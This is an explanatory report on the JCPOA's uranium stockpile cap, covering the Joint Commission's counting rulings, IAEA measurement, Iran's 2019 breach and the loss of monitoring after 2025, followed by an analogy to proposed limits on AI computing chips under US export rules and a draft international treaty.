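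The public waited two days for the EUPP decision, after waiting almost a year for the first. The EU sent it to the IAEA the day after the meeting, and the IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) lists it as published on 12 January 2017. But Bauer and Clawson noted that many other Commission decisions remained unpublished. They proposed that the United States use the consensus rule to block any further approvals until the Commission became more open.

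### Clarification or change

When the EU sent the documents to the IAEA, it described them as clarifications for carrying out the deal, which all the participants had approved. The decisions of 6 January 2016 and 10 January 2017 similarly record "a common understanding of the scope of the relevant commitments". On this view, the Commission had only worked out what the parties meant by the cap. Kirby insisted that it could not change the text.

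A respectable legal argument supports this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about what it means. The JCPOA was a political commitment and not a treaty, but the same reasoning applies by analogy. If all eight members of the Commission agreed that a contaminated glove was not part of Iran's stockpile, no other party was left to object. Kirby said he deferred to a reporter's superior knowledge of the law when the reporter raised the difficulty at the September briefing, pointing out that judges cannot change the text of a law but can greatly affect how officials apply it by the way they interpret it.

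Albright and Stricker thought that the Commission had done more than interpret the deal. They read the deal's exemptions, which mention only fuel and its intermediate products, as intended for future fuel, and thought the negotiators had meant the cap to include LEU that Iran had already made. The Washington Institute also called the result a concession that went beyond the text. But Mojtaba Zolnouri, an Iranian lawmaker, said in the Financial Tribune that Iran was free to keep its nuclear waste because no part of the deal mentioned it.

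Zolnouri's reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 56, which limits the "total" stockpile in any chemical form. If the deal permitted whatever it did not mention, it would not have needed to exempt Russian fuel. The administration's reading is also hard to reconcile with that paragraph, since the limit on "usable" uranium was Kirby's wording. The deal's closest provision is the "readily reconverted" test for fuel made in Iran, which requires a technical finding in each case.

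The conditions are the best evidence that the Commission did more than clarify the deal. An interpretation of paragraph 56 would only have declared contaminated waste outside the stockpile. The Commission also imposed a 15-year ban on recovery facilities, required Iran to store the waste under safeguards and, in 2017, made it flush the EUPP. Apart from the restrictions on near-20% scrap, none of these requirements was in the text of the deal. Iran accepted new obligations in return for a smaller counted stockpile, as it would have done in an amendment.

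There was a strong practical case for the bargain, because the two routes in paragraph 57, sale and dilution, did not suit the waste. Hardly anyone would buy contaminated sludge, and diluting the uranium in it properly would probably have meant extracting it first, which was the capability the other parties did not want Iran to have. Leaving the waste in drums and banning the equipment was arguably safer than applying the text literally. Iran could still have met the cap with the waste included by holding less gas, provided that the waste and the EUPP's hold-up together stayed below 202.8 kg. The exclusion therefore also let Iran hold more gas.

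Albright and Stricker's last argument was that exempting the waste, even if the amounts were small, would set a precedent that made it harder to refuse Iran the next time. The Commission did give way a second time, over the EUPP, but on stricter terms that required Iran to dilute the uranium under IAEA verification within a fixed period.

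## How the stock was measured, and how the limit was passed

The Joint Commission's decisions settled which uranium belonged in the count. The IAEA then had to measure that uranium while the plant at Natanz kept enriching. For the first year, the agency reported only that Iran was under the cap. It published totals from February 2017, and on 1 July 2019 the total exceeded 300 kilograms.

### From cylinders to a total

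Inspectors start with the operator's accounts. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to record each batch of uranium by weight, chemical form and enrichment, and to report any changes. Inspectors then check batches themselves.

Uranium hexafluoride (UF6) is the easiest form to check. It is solid at room temperature, so inspectors can weigh a full cylinder, subtract the weight of the empty one and multiply by 0.676 to get the mass of uranium. They hold a gamma-ray detector against the cylinder wall for a quick reading of the enrichment, and send small samples to a laboratory for an exact one. They check cans of oxide powder in much the same way. Taking a sample from a finished fuel rod would ruin it, so inspectors count rods and assemblies, compare serial numbers and measure the radiation from some of them.

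Measurements of uranium in scrap are less certain. For liquid scrap, inspectors multiply the volume in the tank by the uranium concentration, but they can trust the concentration only if the operator has stirred the tank well. Solid scrap can be uneven too, with most of the uranium in a drum in one corner. Nobody can weigh uranium inside a pipe, so the operator estimates it as the difference between what went into the line and what came out.

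The figures also have to agree across the whole plant. Suppose Natanz takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and Iran declares 100 kg of product at 3.67% and 900 kg of tails. The product should then hold 3.67 kg of uranium-235 and the tails 3.44 kg, or 0.38%. If samples of the tails contain only 0.35%, about 0.3 kg of uranium-235 is unaccounted for, and the product is probably nearer 4% than 3.67%. Because this check depends on knowing the feed, the IAEA also monitored natural uranium, which did not count toward the cap, and followed all of Iran's yellowcake to the conversion plant at Esfahan. In February 2017 it verified one delivery of 125.4 tonnes.

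The deal added instruments that worked between inspectors' visits. An on-line enrichment monitor uses a detector on the product pipe to count gamma rays from uranium-235. It also has sensors for the pressure and temperature of the gas, which show how much uranium is in the pipe. Together, these measurements give the enrichment without anyone opening the pipe. Electronic seals registered any tampering and sent their status to inspectors elsewhere on the site. Once inspectors have weighed and sealed a cylinder, they don't need to weigh it again while the seal is intact. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

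The IAEA put the cost of verifying the deal, including wider inspections under Iran's Additional Protocol, at €9.2 million a year. More than half of that came from voluntary contributions by member states.

### The published totals

In its reports of February, May and September 2016, the IAEA confirmed that the stock was within 300 kg of UF6 and gave some of the component amounts, but no total. Iran was diluting some enriched uranium to the natural level, though only in small amounts. Between March and May, according to the IAEA, it diluted 6.1 kg of uranium as UF6 and 5.9 kg in scrap.

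FDD (2016), a March memo from a Washington research group opposed to the deal, argued that the IAEA should have stated exactly how much enriched uranium had gone to Russia. A year later the agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board of Governors that the Joint Commission's clarifications had made fuller figures possible, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2017) reported. His explanation is plausible, since a total means little until the parties agree on what to leave out. But the Commission had settled the treatment of waste before Implementation Day, and the main question still open in 2016 was the uranium stuck in the EUPP. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States praised the new detail and Iran criticized it.

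The table uses the IAEA's report from each February and the two reports leading up to the breach. Quantities are in kilograms of uranium, and the cap is 202.8 kg. A dash means the table gives only a total for that date.

| Date | Total | Share of cap | UF6 | Oxides and material in process | Fuel rods and assemblies | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | not published | at most 100% | – | – | – | – |
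| 18 February 2017 | 101.7 | 50% | 53.6 | 37.1 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 February 2018 | 109.5 | 54% | 96.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| February 2019 | 163.8 | 81% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 May 2019 | 174.1 | 86% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 | 101% | 184.1 | 10.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

*Iran complying with JCPOA though its stock of low-enriched uranium growing* gives the two totals from early 2019 and correctly compares them with 202.8 kg. DW's *Iran still complying with nuclear deal, says IAEA* (2019) compares them with 300 kg, which makes it look as if Iran had 126 kg to spare when it had less than 29 kg.

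The categories show what was in Iran's counted stock but not what had left it. Between February 2017 and February 2018, oxides and material in process fell by 31 kg and fuel by more than 5 kg. Iran could have removed this uranium from the count by diluting it, irradiating it in the TRR or discarding it as waste. The IAEA described each total as "based on the JCPOA and decisions of the Joint Commission" and named the decisions in a footnote, but it did not list the quantities they excluded. The totals also covered only uranium enriched up to 3.67%, so they left out TRR fuel, including the first 5 kg batch of near-20% oxide in unfinished plates, which had arrived in Iran by February 2017.

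The Institute for Science and International Security complained in 2019 that the quantity and chemical form of the exempt LEU were still secret, and that the IAEA gave no inventory of all Iran's LEU. The complaint was accurate for most of the exempt material.

The one exception came in February 2017, when the IAEA published an official figure for the uranium stuck in the EUPP: 99.9 kg, at the bottom of Albright and Stricker's estimated range. The agency had rejected Iran's earlier figure as too high, and Iran sent the new one on 19 February, almost three weeks after it started to flush the plant. Adding the 99.9 kg to the published total gives 201.6 kg. Murphy (2017), in *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*, concluded that the ruling had cut the stock in half.

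It is probably too simple to say that the Commission's decision of January 2017 halved the stock. In February 2016 the IAEA said in a footnote that the stock included 20 to 40 kg that Iran considered recoverable from the plant's lines. Iran recovered 35.7 kg of it by late April, which left 99.9 kg in the lines. The agency never stated whether it had counted that remainder during 2016. If it had not, the decision approved an existing practice and the stock did not halve.

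### The breach of July 2019

Iran stayed under the cap for more than a year after President Trump left the deal in May 2018. On 3 May 2019 the US State Department announced that anyone who helped to move enriched uranium out of Iran in exchange for natural uranium would risk sanctions. Iran had used this kind of swap to get under the cap in 2015. The department also said it would no longer allow other countries to store heavy water that Iran produced above its limit.

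Five days later President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer be bound by the 300 kg cap. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, he added that Iran would exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days if the remaining parties did not deliver sanctions relief. At the end of that month the IAEA (2019) still reported no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz's main plant and no enrichment above 3.67%.

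Iran then sped up enrichment. On 17 June the spokesman of its atomic energy organisation, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said that Iran had quadrupled the rate, had recently raised it further, and would pass 300 kg in ten days. Baghishov, who reported this for the Azerbaijani agency Trend, cited a source close to Iran's enrichment projects who said inspectors had found the stock still under the limit in the last week of June.

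The Joint Commission met in Vienna on 28 June to try to save the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the meeting that INSTEX was working. They had set up this channel so that companies could trade with Iran without sending money through banks exposed to US sanctions. The Iranian delegate, Abbas Araqchi, called this a step forward but not enough. INSTEX was meant at first for food, medicine and medical devices, and it did nothing to restore the swap of enriched for natural uranium.

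On 1 July the IAEA verified 205.0 kg of uranium, 2.2 kg over the cap, an excess equivalent to about 3.3 kg of UF6. Iran had announced the breach itself, so nobody disputed the measurement, but the excess was small enough to depend on which materials counted. Iran held 184.1 kg of uranium as gas, equivalent to about 272 kg of UF6, and would still have been under a cap that applied only to gas. Oxides, fuel and scrap took the total over, and the 6.2 kg in scrap was nearly three times the excess. Iran could have got back under the cap by turning half of that scrap into waste, but it wanted the other parties to notice the breach.

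Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif called the excess "our right reserved in the nuclear deal", as quoted in RFE/RL's *UN Watchdog Verifies Iran Exceeded Cap On Uranium Stockpile* (2019). He relied on a passage in which Iran says it will treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The passage supports his claim that Iran had warned the other parties, but the excess still broke the cap.

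A week later, on 8 July, Iran told the IAEA that it was enriching uranium to about 4.5%. The same day, according to the IAEA (2019), on-line monitors confirmed that enrichment was above 3.67%, and inspectors took samples for laboratory analysis.

### Why the cap needed an outlet

The stock grows each month by the amount the plant produces minus the amount that leaves the count, so if nothing leaves, any steady output eventually exceeds the cap. On 20 May 2019 Iran had room for another 28.7 kg of uranium. If 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges had produced the 100 kg of UF6 a month that analysts expected in 2015, Iran would have reached the cap in 13 days.

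Iran chose to reach the cap in July 2019. After the export route closed, it could still have diluted the excess or stopped the centrifuges. Between February and May, the stock grew by about 3.4 kg a month. At that pace it would have taken another eight months to reach the cap, unless the figure was net of exports that now had to stop. Between 20 May and 1 July, the stock grew at about 22 kg a month.

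The American measure nevertheless changed what the cap demanded of Iran. A buyer could have supplied natural uranium and also paid Iran for the enrichment work. If Iran had instead diluted each month's output with that month's tails, it would have run 5,060 centrifuges and ended up with the natural uranium it started with. It could have preserved only its skills and its claim to a right to enrich.

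A defender of the measure could reply that this was the intention, since Washington wanted Iran to stop enriching and the deal let Iran dilute the excess instead of selling it. But the other parties had accepted that Iran would enrich, and had promised to help it conclude a commercial contract for the excess. A state that had left the deal could block that contract by threatening the buyer, and the deal had no rule for that case. The parties could have agreed, for example, that Iran would enrich less as it lost exports, or that excess gas under IAEA seal in another country would not count until a sale was possible. The first rule would have required Iran to accept lower output and the second would have required another country to ignore American sanctions, and in mid-2019 neither was willing.

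### The count from 2019 to 2025

The IAEA kept publishing totals in the same unit after Iran stopped treating the cap as a limit. The Iraqi Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported 213.5 kg in July 2019 and 241.6 kg at the end of August. Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, gives 1,571.6 kg for 20 May 2020. The table shows the total up to the attacks of June 2025.

| Date | Total uranium | Multiple of the cap | Highest enrichment reported |
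|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 kg | 1.01 | 3.67% |
| Late August 2019 | 241.6 kg | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| 20 May 2020 | 1,571.6 kg | 7.7 | 4.5% |
| Late May 2021 | 3,241 kg | 16 | 60% |
| September 2021 | 2,441.3 kg | 12 | 60% |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 kg | 49 | 60% |

By the spring of 2021, Iran was adding more uranium to its stock in a quarter than the cap allowed it to hold in total. Murphy (2021), in *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites*, reported an increase of 273 kg since the previous quarterly report. The stock then included 62.8 kg enriched to 20% and 2.4 kg enriched to 60%. The total fell later that year because Iran used some of its low-enriched gas to produce more highly enriched uranium.

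The May 2021 total was also an estimate. Iran had told the agency on 15 February that it would stop the deal's transparency measures on 23 February. IAEA (2021) lists these as including the "use of modern technologies", the long-term presence of inspectors, the measures for enrichment and for yellowcake, and access under the JCPOA. Iran also stopped applying its Additional Protocol. The ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors could still weigh and sample declared material. But they could no longer rely on daily access or automatic instrument readings, and had to use operating records to fill the gaps between visits.

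The estimate was still good enough for most purposes. In June 2025 the IAEA had itself verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, and the other 8 kg was presumably gas that Iran had made since the last check. An error of a few kilograms could have decided whether Iran had passed the cap in July 2019, but it hardly mattered when the stock was 49 times the cap. A more serious gap was that from February 2021 inspectors had no access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges, so they could not tell whether Iran had machines at an undeclared plant.

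The last count broke down as follows.

| Material on 13 June 2025 | Uranium | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 11.8 |
| UF6 enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 29.7 |
| UF6 enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 0.9 |
| UF6 enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 2.2 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg | 4.1 |

The gas enriched to up to 60% accounted for about half of the separative work in the UF6, assuming that it was all near 60% and the rest of the gas was near the top of its range.

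### The loss of the count after June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA resumed inspections at the Bushehr power plant in late August (IAEA, 2026), but Bushehr's fuel had never been part of the count.

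Diplomats came close to restoring access once. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Araqchi, by then foreign minister, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran took no steps to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In a resolution adopted on 20 November, IAEA (2025), the Board of Governors regretted that Iran had given no information about the stock for five months. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

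The legal basis of the limit had changed in the meantime. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of the old UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The Security Council resolutions behind those sanctions, passed between 2006 and 2010, require Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activity, whereas the JCPOA allowed some enrichment. But they set no limit in kilograms on the uranium Iran already has, so it could comply with the suspension and still keep all 9,874.9 kg.

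Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow. If so, the total has not grown since June 2025 and may have shrunk, because the strikes could have ruptured or buried cylinders. Nobody outside Iran can confirm either possibility. By June 2026 the IAEA could provide no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring.

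The location of the gas enriched up to 60% matters most. It contains 440.9 kg of uranium and weighs about 650 kg as UF6, so one lorry could carry it. Iran had stored this gas, along with gas enriched up to 20%, in a tunnel complex at Esfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked to verify the material. Iran, which had already called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", replied that the complex had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

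An enrichment plant that no inspector has ever seen adds to the uncertainty. Iran declared it, also at Esfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw and described in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Esfahan tunnels, though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts were unknown.

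If inspectors return, they will have to weigh and sample what they find and compare it with the estimate for 13 June 2025. A shortfall could mean that gas had leaked from a damaged cylinder or lay under rubble, or that Iran had enriched it further or moved it. Inspectors would normally use seals and cameras to tell these cases apart, but the record has a gap of well over a year. The agency would have to rely on numbered cylinders, plant records and samples from the wreckage, and might never be able to explain some of the difference.

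In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the United States and the three European powers told the Board, in a statement published by the UK government (2026), that the IAEA had lost "all visibility" of the highly enriched uranium for over a year. In its November report the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though it did not claim that Iran had diverted any. It encouraged Iran to let inspectors back in gradually. The four powers were still demanding access on 19 November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

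### Proposals for a new limit

The most recent attempt at an agreement dealt with the existing stock and left any future cap open. In early June 2026, Reuters (2026) reported that negotiators were aiming for a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later. On 17 June Presidents Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that addressed those issues in outline. The IAEA summarised it in its November report, and the Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of that report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to the summary, a final agreement would settle what happened to the accumulated material, and one option was to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. The summary gives no limit in kilograms and no enrichment level to dilute to. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and eleven days later Iran's deputy foreign minister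 said that the United States had stopped carrying out its side and that Iran was responding in kind.

The 300 kg cap would be a poor fit for on-site dilution. Mixing the 440.9 kg at 60% with natural uranium to reach 3.67% would produce about 8.8 tonnes, or 44 times the cap, though the 440.9 kg is less than a twentieth of the stock. Diluting it to the natural level would remove it from a count like the JCPOA's, but would need about 64 tonnes of tails at 0.3% for the 60% material alone. Negotiators who wanted to keep the uranium in Iran at reactor grade would have to accept a cap many times larger than the old one or limit the stock in a unit other than mass.

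## Which chips would count toward a limit on AI computing power

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, so several proposals for controlling AI start with the chips. Like the cap on Iran's uranium, a cap on installed computing power would set a total for a country or a company, and somebody would have to decide which chips to count.

No treaty limits AI computing power. The closest thing in law was the US AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited how much computing power exporters could send to most countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed proposal for a chip inventory. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable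 than humans, which MIRI regards as a threat to human survival.

### From chips to a common unit

AI chips differ so much in speed that a limit on their number would favour whoever bought the fastest ones. Proposals therefore convert them to a common unit. One is the H100-equivalent, based on an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP):

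TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition in each one separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip uses, and including it makes scores comparable between chips rated at different sizes. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the halved bit length cancels the gain, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 either way. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its H100-equivalents.

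Counting TPP is easier than measuring uranium. A chip's design determines its TPP, and chips are separate objects that usually have serial numbers, so two inspectors who apply the same rules to the same chips should get the same total.

The unit does share a weakness with the uranium cap, which measured mass regardless of enrichment. TPP measures how fast a chip calculates but not its memory, which matters a great deal for running large models. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, rates about 2,370 TPP, or 0.15 of an H100, but has 96 GB of fast memory where the H100 has 80 GB. A country could fill a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents with some 668,000 H20s, which would have about eight times the memory of 100,000 H100s.

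### Three rules that use the unit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote the diffusion rule. The rule exempted 18 allies, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), from its country limits. China, Russia, Iran and other restricted countries had no allocation. Every other country had what JD Supra's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports of AI Chips* calls a "cumulative maximum installed base allocation" of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 49,900 H100-equivalents. According to LexBlog, some countries could qualify for up to twice as much. The allocation did not depend on population or economic size, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *The Parting Blow* that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation.

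BIS planned to count exports, despite the words "installed base". According to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, an exporter had to apply separately for each country, state the total TPP of the order and attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order. The count was to start on the rule's effective date, 13 January 2025, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, so chips that a country had imported earlier would not count against its allocation. Chips that broke after being counted would still use up part of the allocation, because a running total of exports does not fall when chips fail.

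Under BIS's *Part 740*, an exporter could send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single final recipient without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. These small orders did not count toward a country's allocation, which applied only to licences for larger orders. Thirty buyers in one country, each importing the maximum, could have received about 51,000 H100-equivalents in a single year, more than the country's entire three-year allocation. If the recipient was a company based in one of the allied countries, it could count the chips against the limit of whichever other entity would operate them.

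Exporters never had to comply with these limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), though people often date the rescission to the 2025 announcement.

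The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would regulate chips by how many are grouped together, with no national total. A "covered chip cluster" is any set with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. A country would have to keep every covered cluster at a site declared to the treaty's technical body and open to inspectors. The memory threshold matters for chips like the H20, which have a lot of memory for their speed. A site could hold 106 H20s without passing the speed threshold, but only 13 without passing the memory threshold.

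The third rule replaced the diffusion rule in November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Rule | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | What the limit applies to |
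|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 253,184 | 16 | Chips kept together outside a declared site |
| US rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 | Computing power that one data centre, or several linked ones, provides to the listed companies |
| Diffusion rule, small orders | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | One recipient in one calendar year |
| Diffusion rule, country allocation | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | One country from 2025 to 2027 |

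Scher and colleagues borrow the term "breakout" from nuclear policy to mean an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The precedents they cite for their chip register are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, in which the parties listed their capital ships and tonnage, the START I treaty on nuclear missiles, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's inspections of declared nuclear sites. The comparisons below with the Joint Commission's rulings on Iranian uranium are not theirs.

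### Failed chips and chips in boxes

Article V of the draft treaty settles in advance whether broken, defective and surplus chips count, a question the JCPOA left open for waste and uranium stuck in equipment. These chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight or sell salvaged parts without permission. The Joint Commission had a similar aim when it banned recovery plants for Iran's waste.

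The draft treaty sets no cap on the total, so this rule requires little more of an owner than storage and paperwork. With a numerical cap, each dead chip would take the place of a working one until an inspector certified its destruction, and slow inspections would reduce the computing power the owner could have. A cap would therefore need a deadline for certification, or a grace period like the 120 days that the Commission gave Iran to flush its powder plant. But if the owner's word were enough to remove a dead chip from the count, the owner could make room by falsely declaring working chips dead.

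The draft's definition of a cluster also covers spares in a warehouse, since chips in the same place form a set even if nobody has wired them together. But the technical body would track new chips from fabrication until someone installed them at a declared site, and the country where they were waiting would not need to count them as part of a working cluster. The diffusion rule went further for chips in the supply chain. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, one exception let private companies outside restricted countries receive certain chips without a licence if the final use was the "development, production, or storage" of those chips.

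If a cap is meant to limit what a country could do at short notice, there is a strong case for counting spare chips. An owner with empty racks and enough power and cooling could probably install boxed chips within weeks. An owner without these would have to build them first, and would be limited mainly by electrical capacity. Iran's uranium waste was much further from use than spare chips are.

### Gaming cards and small clusters

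Graphics cards for video games can also train and run AI models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. Scher and colleagues define AI chips to include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it. They do not want the limit to affect ordinary owners, and they note that nobody would reach 16 H100-equivalents by keeping a few old games consoles. It would take 48 RTX 4090s in one place to reach that threshold.

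US export rules start with the individual chip. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main category as chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is also high enough. An RTX 4090 is fast enough to meet the first threshold, but the rules also consider whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centres, which separates gaming cards from AI chips by their intended buyer. This is convenient for trade because most gaming cards end up in home computers, but it would be a poor rule for a cap because a buyer can link several thousand gaming cards in a warehouse.

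The draft treaty leaves chips below its threshold alone as long as their owners do not link them up, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and the chips would need about two years to reach the amount of training computation that the draft prohibits. The threshold is a compromise, because a lower one would catch more small users but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites of 100,000 chips easily and sites of 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and think that sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

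A minimum quantity, which the JCPOA lacked, avoids disputes over trivial amounts, but the exempt amounts can add up. In theory, a country could keep 100,000 H100-equivalents off the register by spreading them across 6,250 sites of 16 each. The draft forbids countries to break up existing clusters to avoid the rule, and calls for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters. Its commentary suggests monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Registering every such chip and sale would be stricter, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because they expect few chips to be left over once the clusters are registered.

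### Chips that only run models

Developers use chips mainly to train new models and to run finished ones to answer customers' requests, a job engineers call inference. A government worried about more powerful models has a reason to exempt chips that only run existing ones. The JCPOA's test for counting Iranian-made reactor fuel was whether Iran could readily turn it back into UF6.

Chips fail that test badly because the same H100 can run models for customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, with only a change of software. Of the chips a cap might leave out, those reserved for running models are the easiest to bring back into forbidden use, and they could also be the most numerous.

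Scher and colleagues therefore do not exempt them from the register. Owners could keep running old models, but only at declared sites where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would limit how chips are used instead of the chips themselves. AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the share going to research on more capable models would fall to, for example, 15%. In the proposal's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

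A cap on research as a share of computing power would give the owner a reason to count more chips, whereas a cap on the total stock would give it a reason to count fewer. The illustration expresses each use as a share of all the company's computing power, including the 7% that is idle, so a larger total allows more research. If a company has 80,000 H100-equivalents running, a 15% cap allows 12,000 for research. If it can also count another 45,000 that are in boxes, broken or elsewhere, the cap allows 18,750.

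Under the US rule of November 2026, suppliers need no licence if a data centre provides computing power exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter analysis, reports that the exemption covers ranking, filtering and suggesting but not generating content, and that BIS decides how to interpret and check it. The exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Such a company does need recommender systems, but the same chips could also train a language model.

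### Chips in another country

A national total could include the chips on a country's territory or the chips its companies own. The diffusion rule counted chips mainly by destination, so a German company's data centre in Brazil would have used Brazil's allocation. It also limited where approved American and allied companies could place their computing power, according to LexBlog. The draft treaty makes each government responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, which would put chips on the host country's register regardless of who owned them.

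Location is a poor test for chips, although it was the better test for uranium. Whoever owns or rents a chip can use it from anywhere over an ordinary network connection. If a cap counted only the chips at home, a country could do all its training abroad and report no chips. This loophole is larger than the one exposed by Iran's heavy water in Oman, because Iran could not use the heavy water while it was there.

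American export controls had this gap because they covered physical shipments, while Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop the use of remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The rule assigns computing power to the customer's headquarters and adds together "linked data centers", facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. It also covers changes of use. Chips already at a foreign data centre can come under control if the operator starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Similarly, the IAEA returned an exempt fuel assembly to Iran's count in 2024.

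ChinaTalk also notes a gap in the customer test. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

How much of China's computing power is abroad depends on the counting rule. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's total. The share rises to a third, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it assumes are the ones China could use to train the most advanced models. In April 2026, using an earlier model, it had estimated the rented share of the total at more than a third. It calls its figures illustrative.

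### One stock, six totals

Suppose a country's companies own 125,000 H100-equivalents. At home, 80,000 are running, 15,000 are in boxes, and 10,000 have failed and are waiting for disposal. The other 20,000 are running abroad.

| What the cap counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Chips running at home | 80,000 |
| Working chips at home, including those in boxes | 95,000 |
| Running chips, wherever they are | 100,000 |
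| All chips at home, including failed ones | 105,000 |
| Working chips, wherever they are | 115,000 |
| Every chip that the companies own | 125,000 |

Under a cap of 100,000, the country would be 20% below the limit by the first rule and 25% above it by the last, with no measurement error in any of the totals. Whether Iran breached its cap in July 2019 likewise depended on whether scrap counted.

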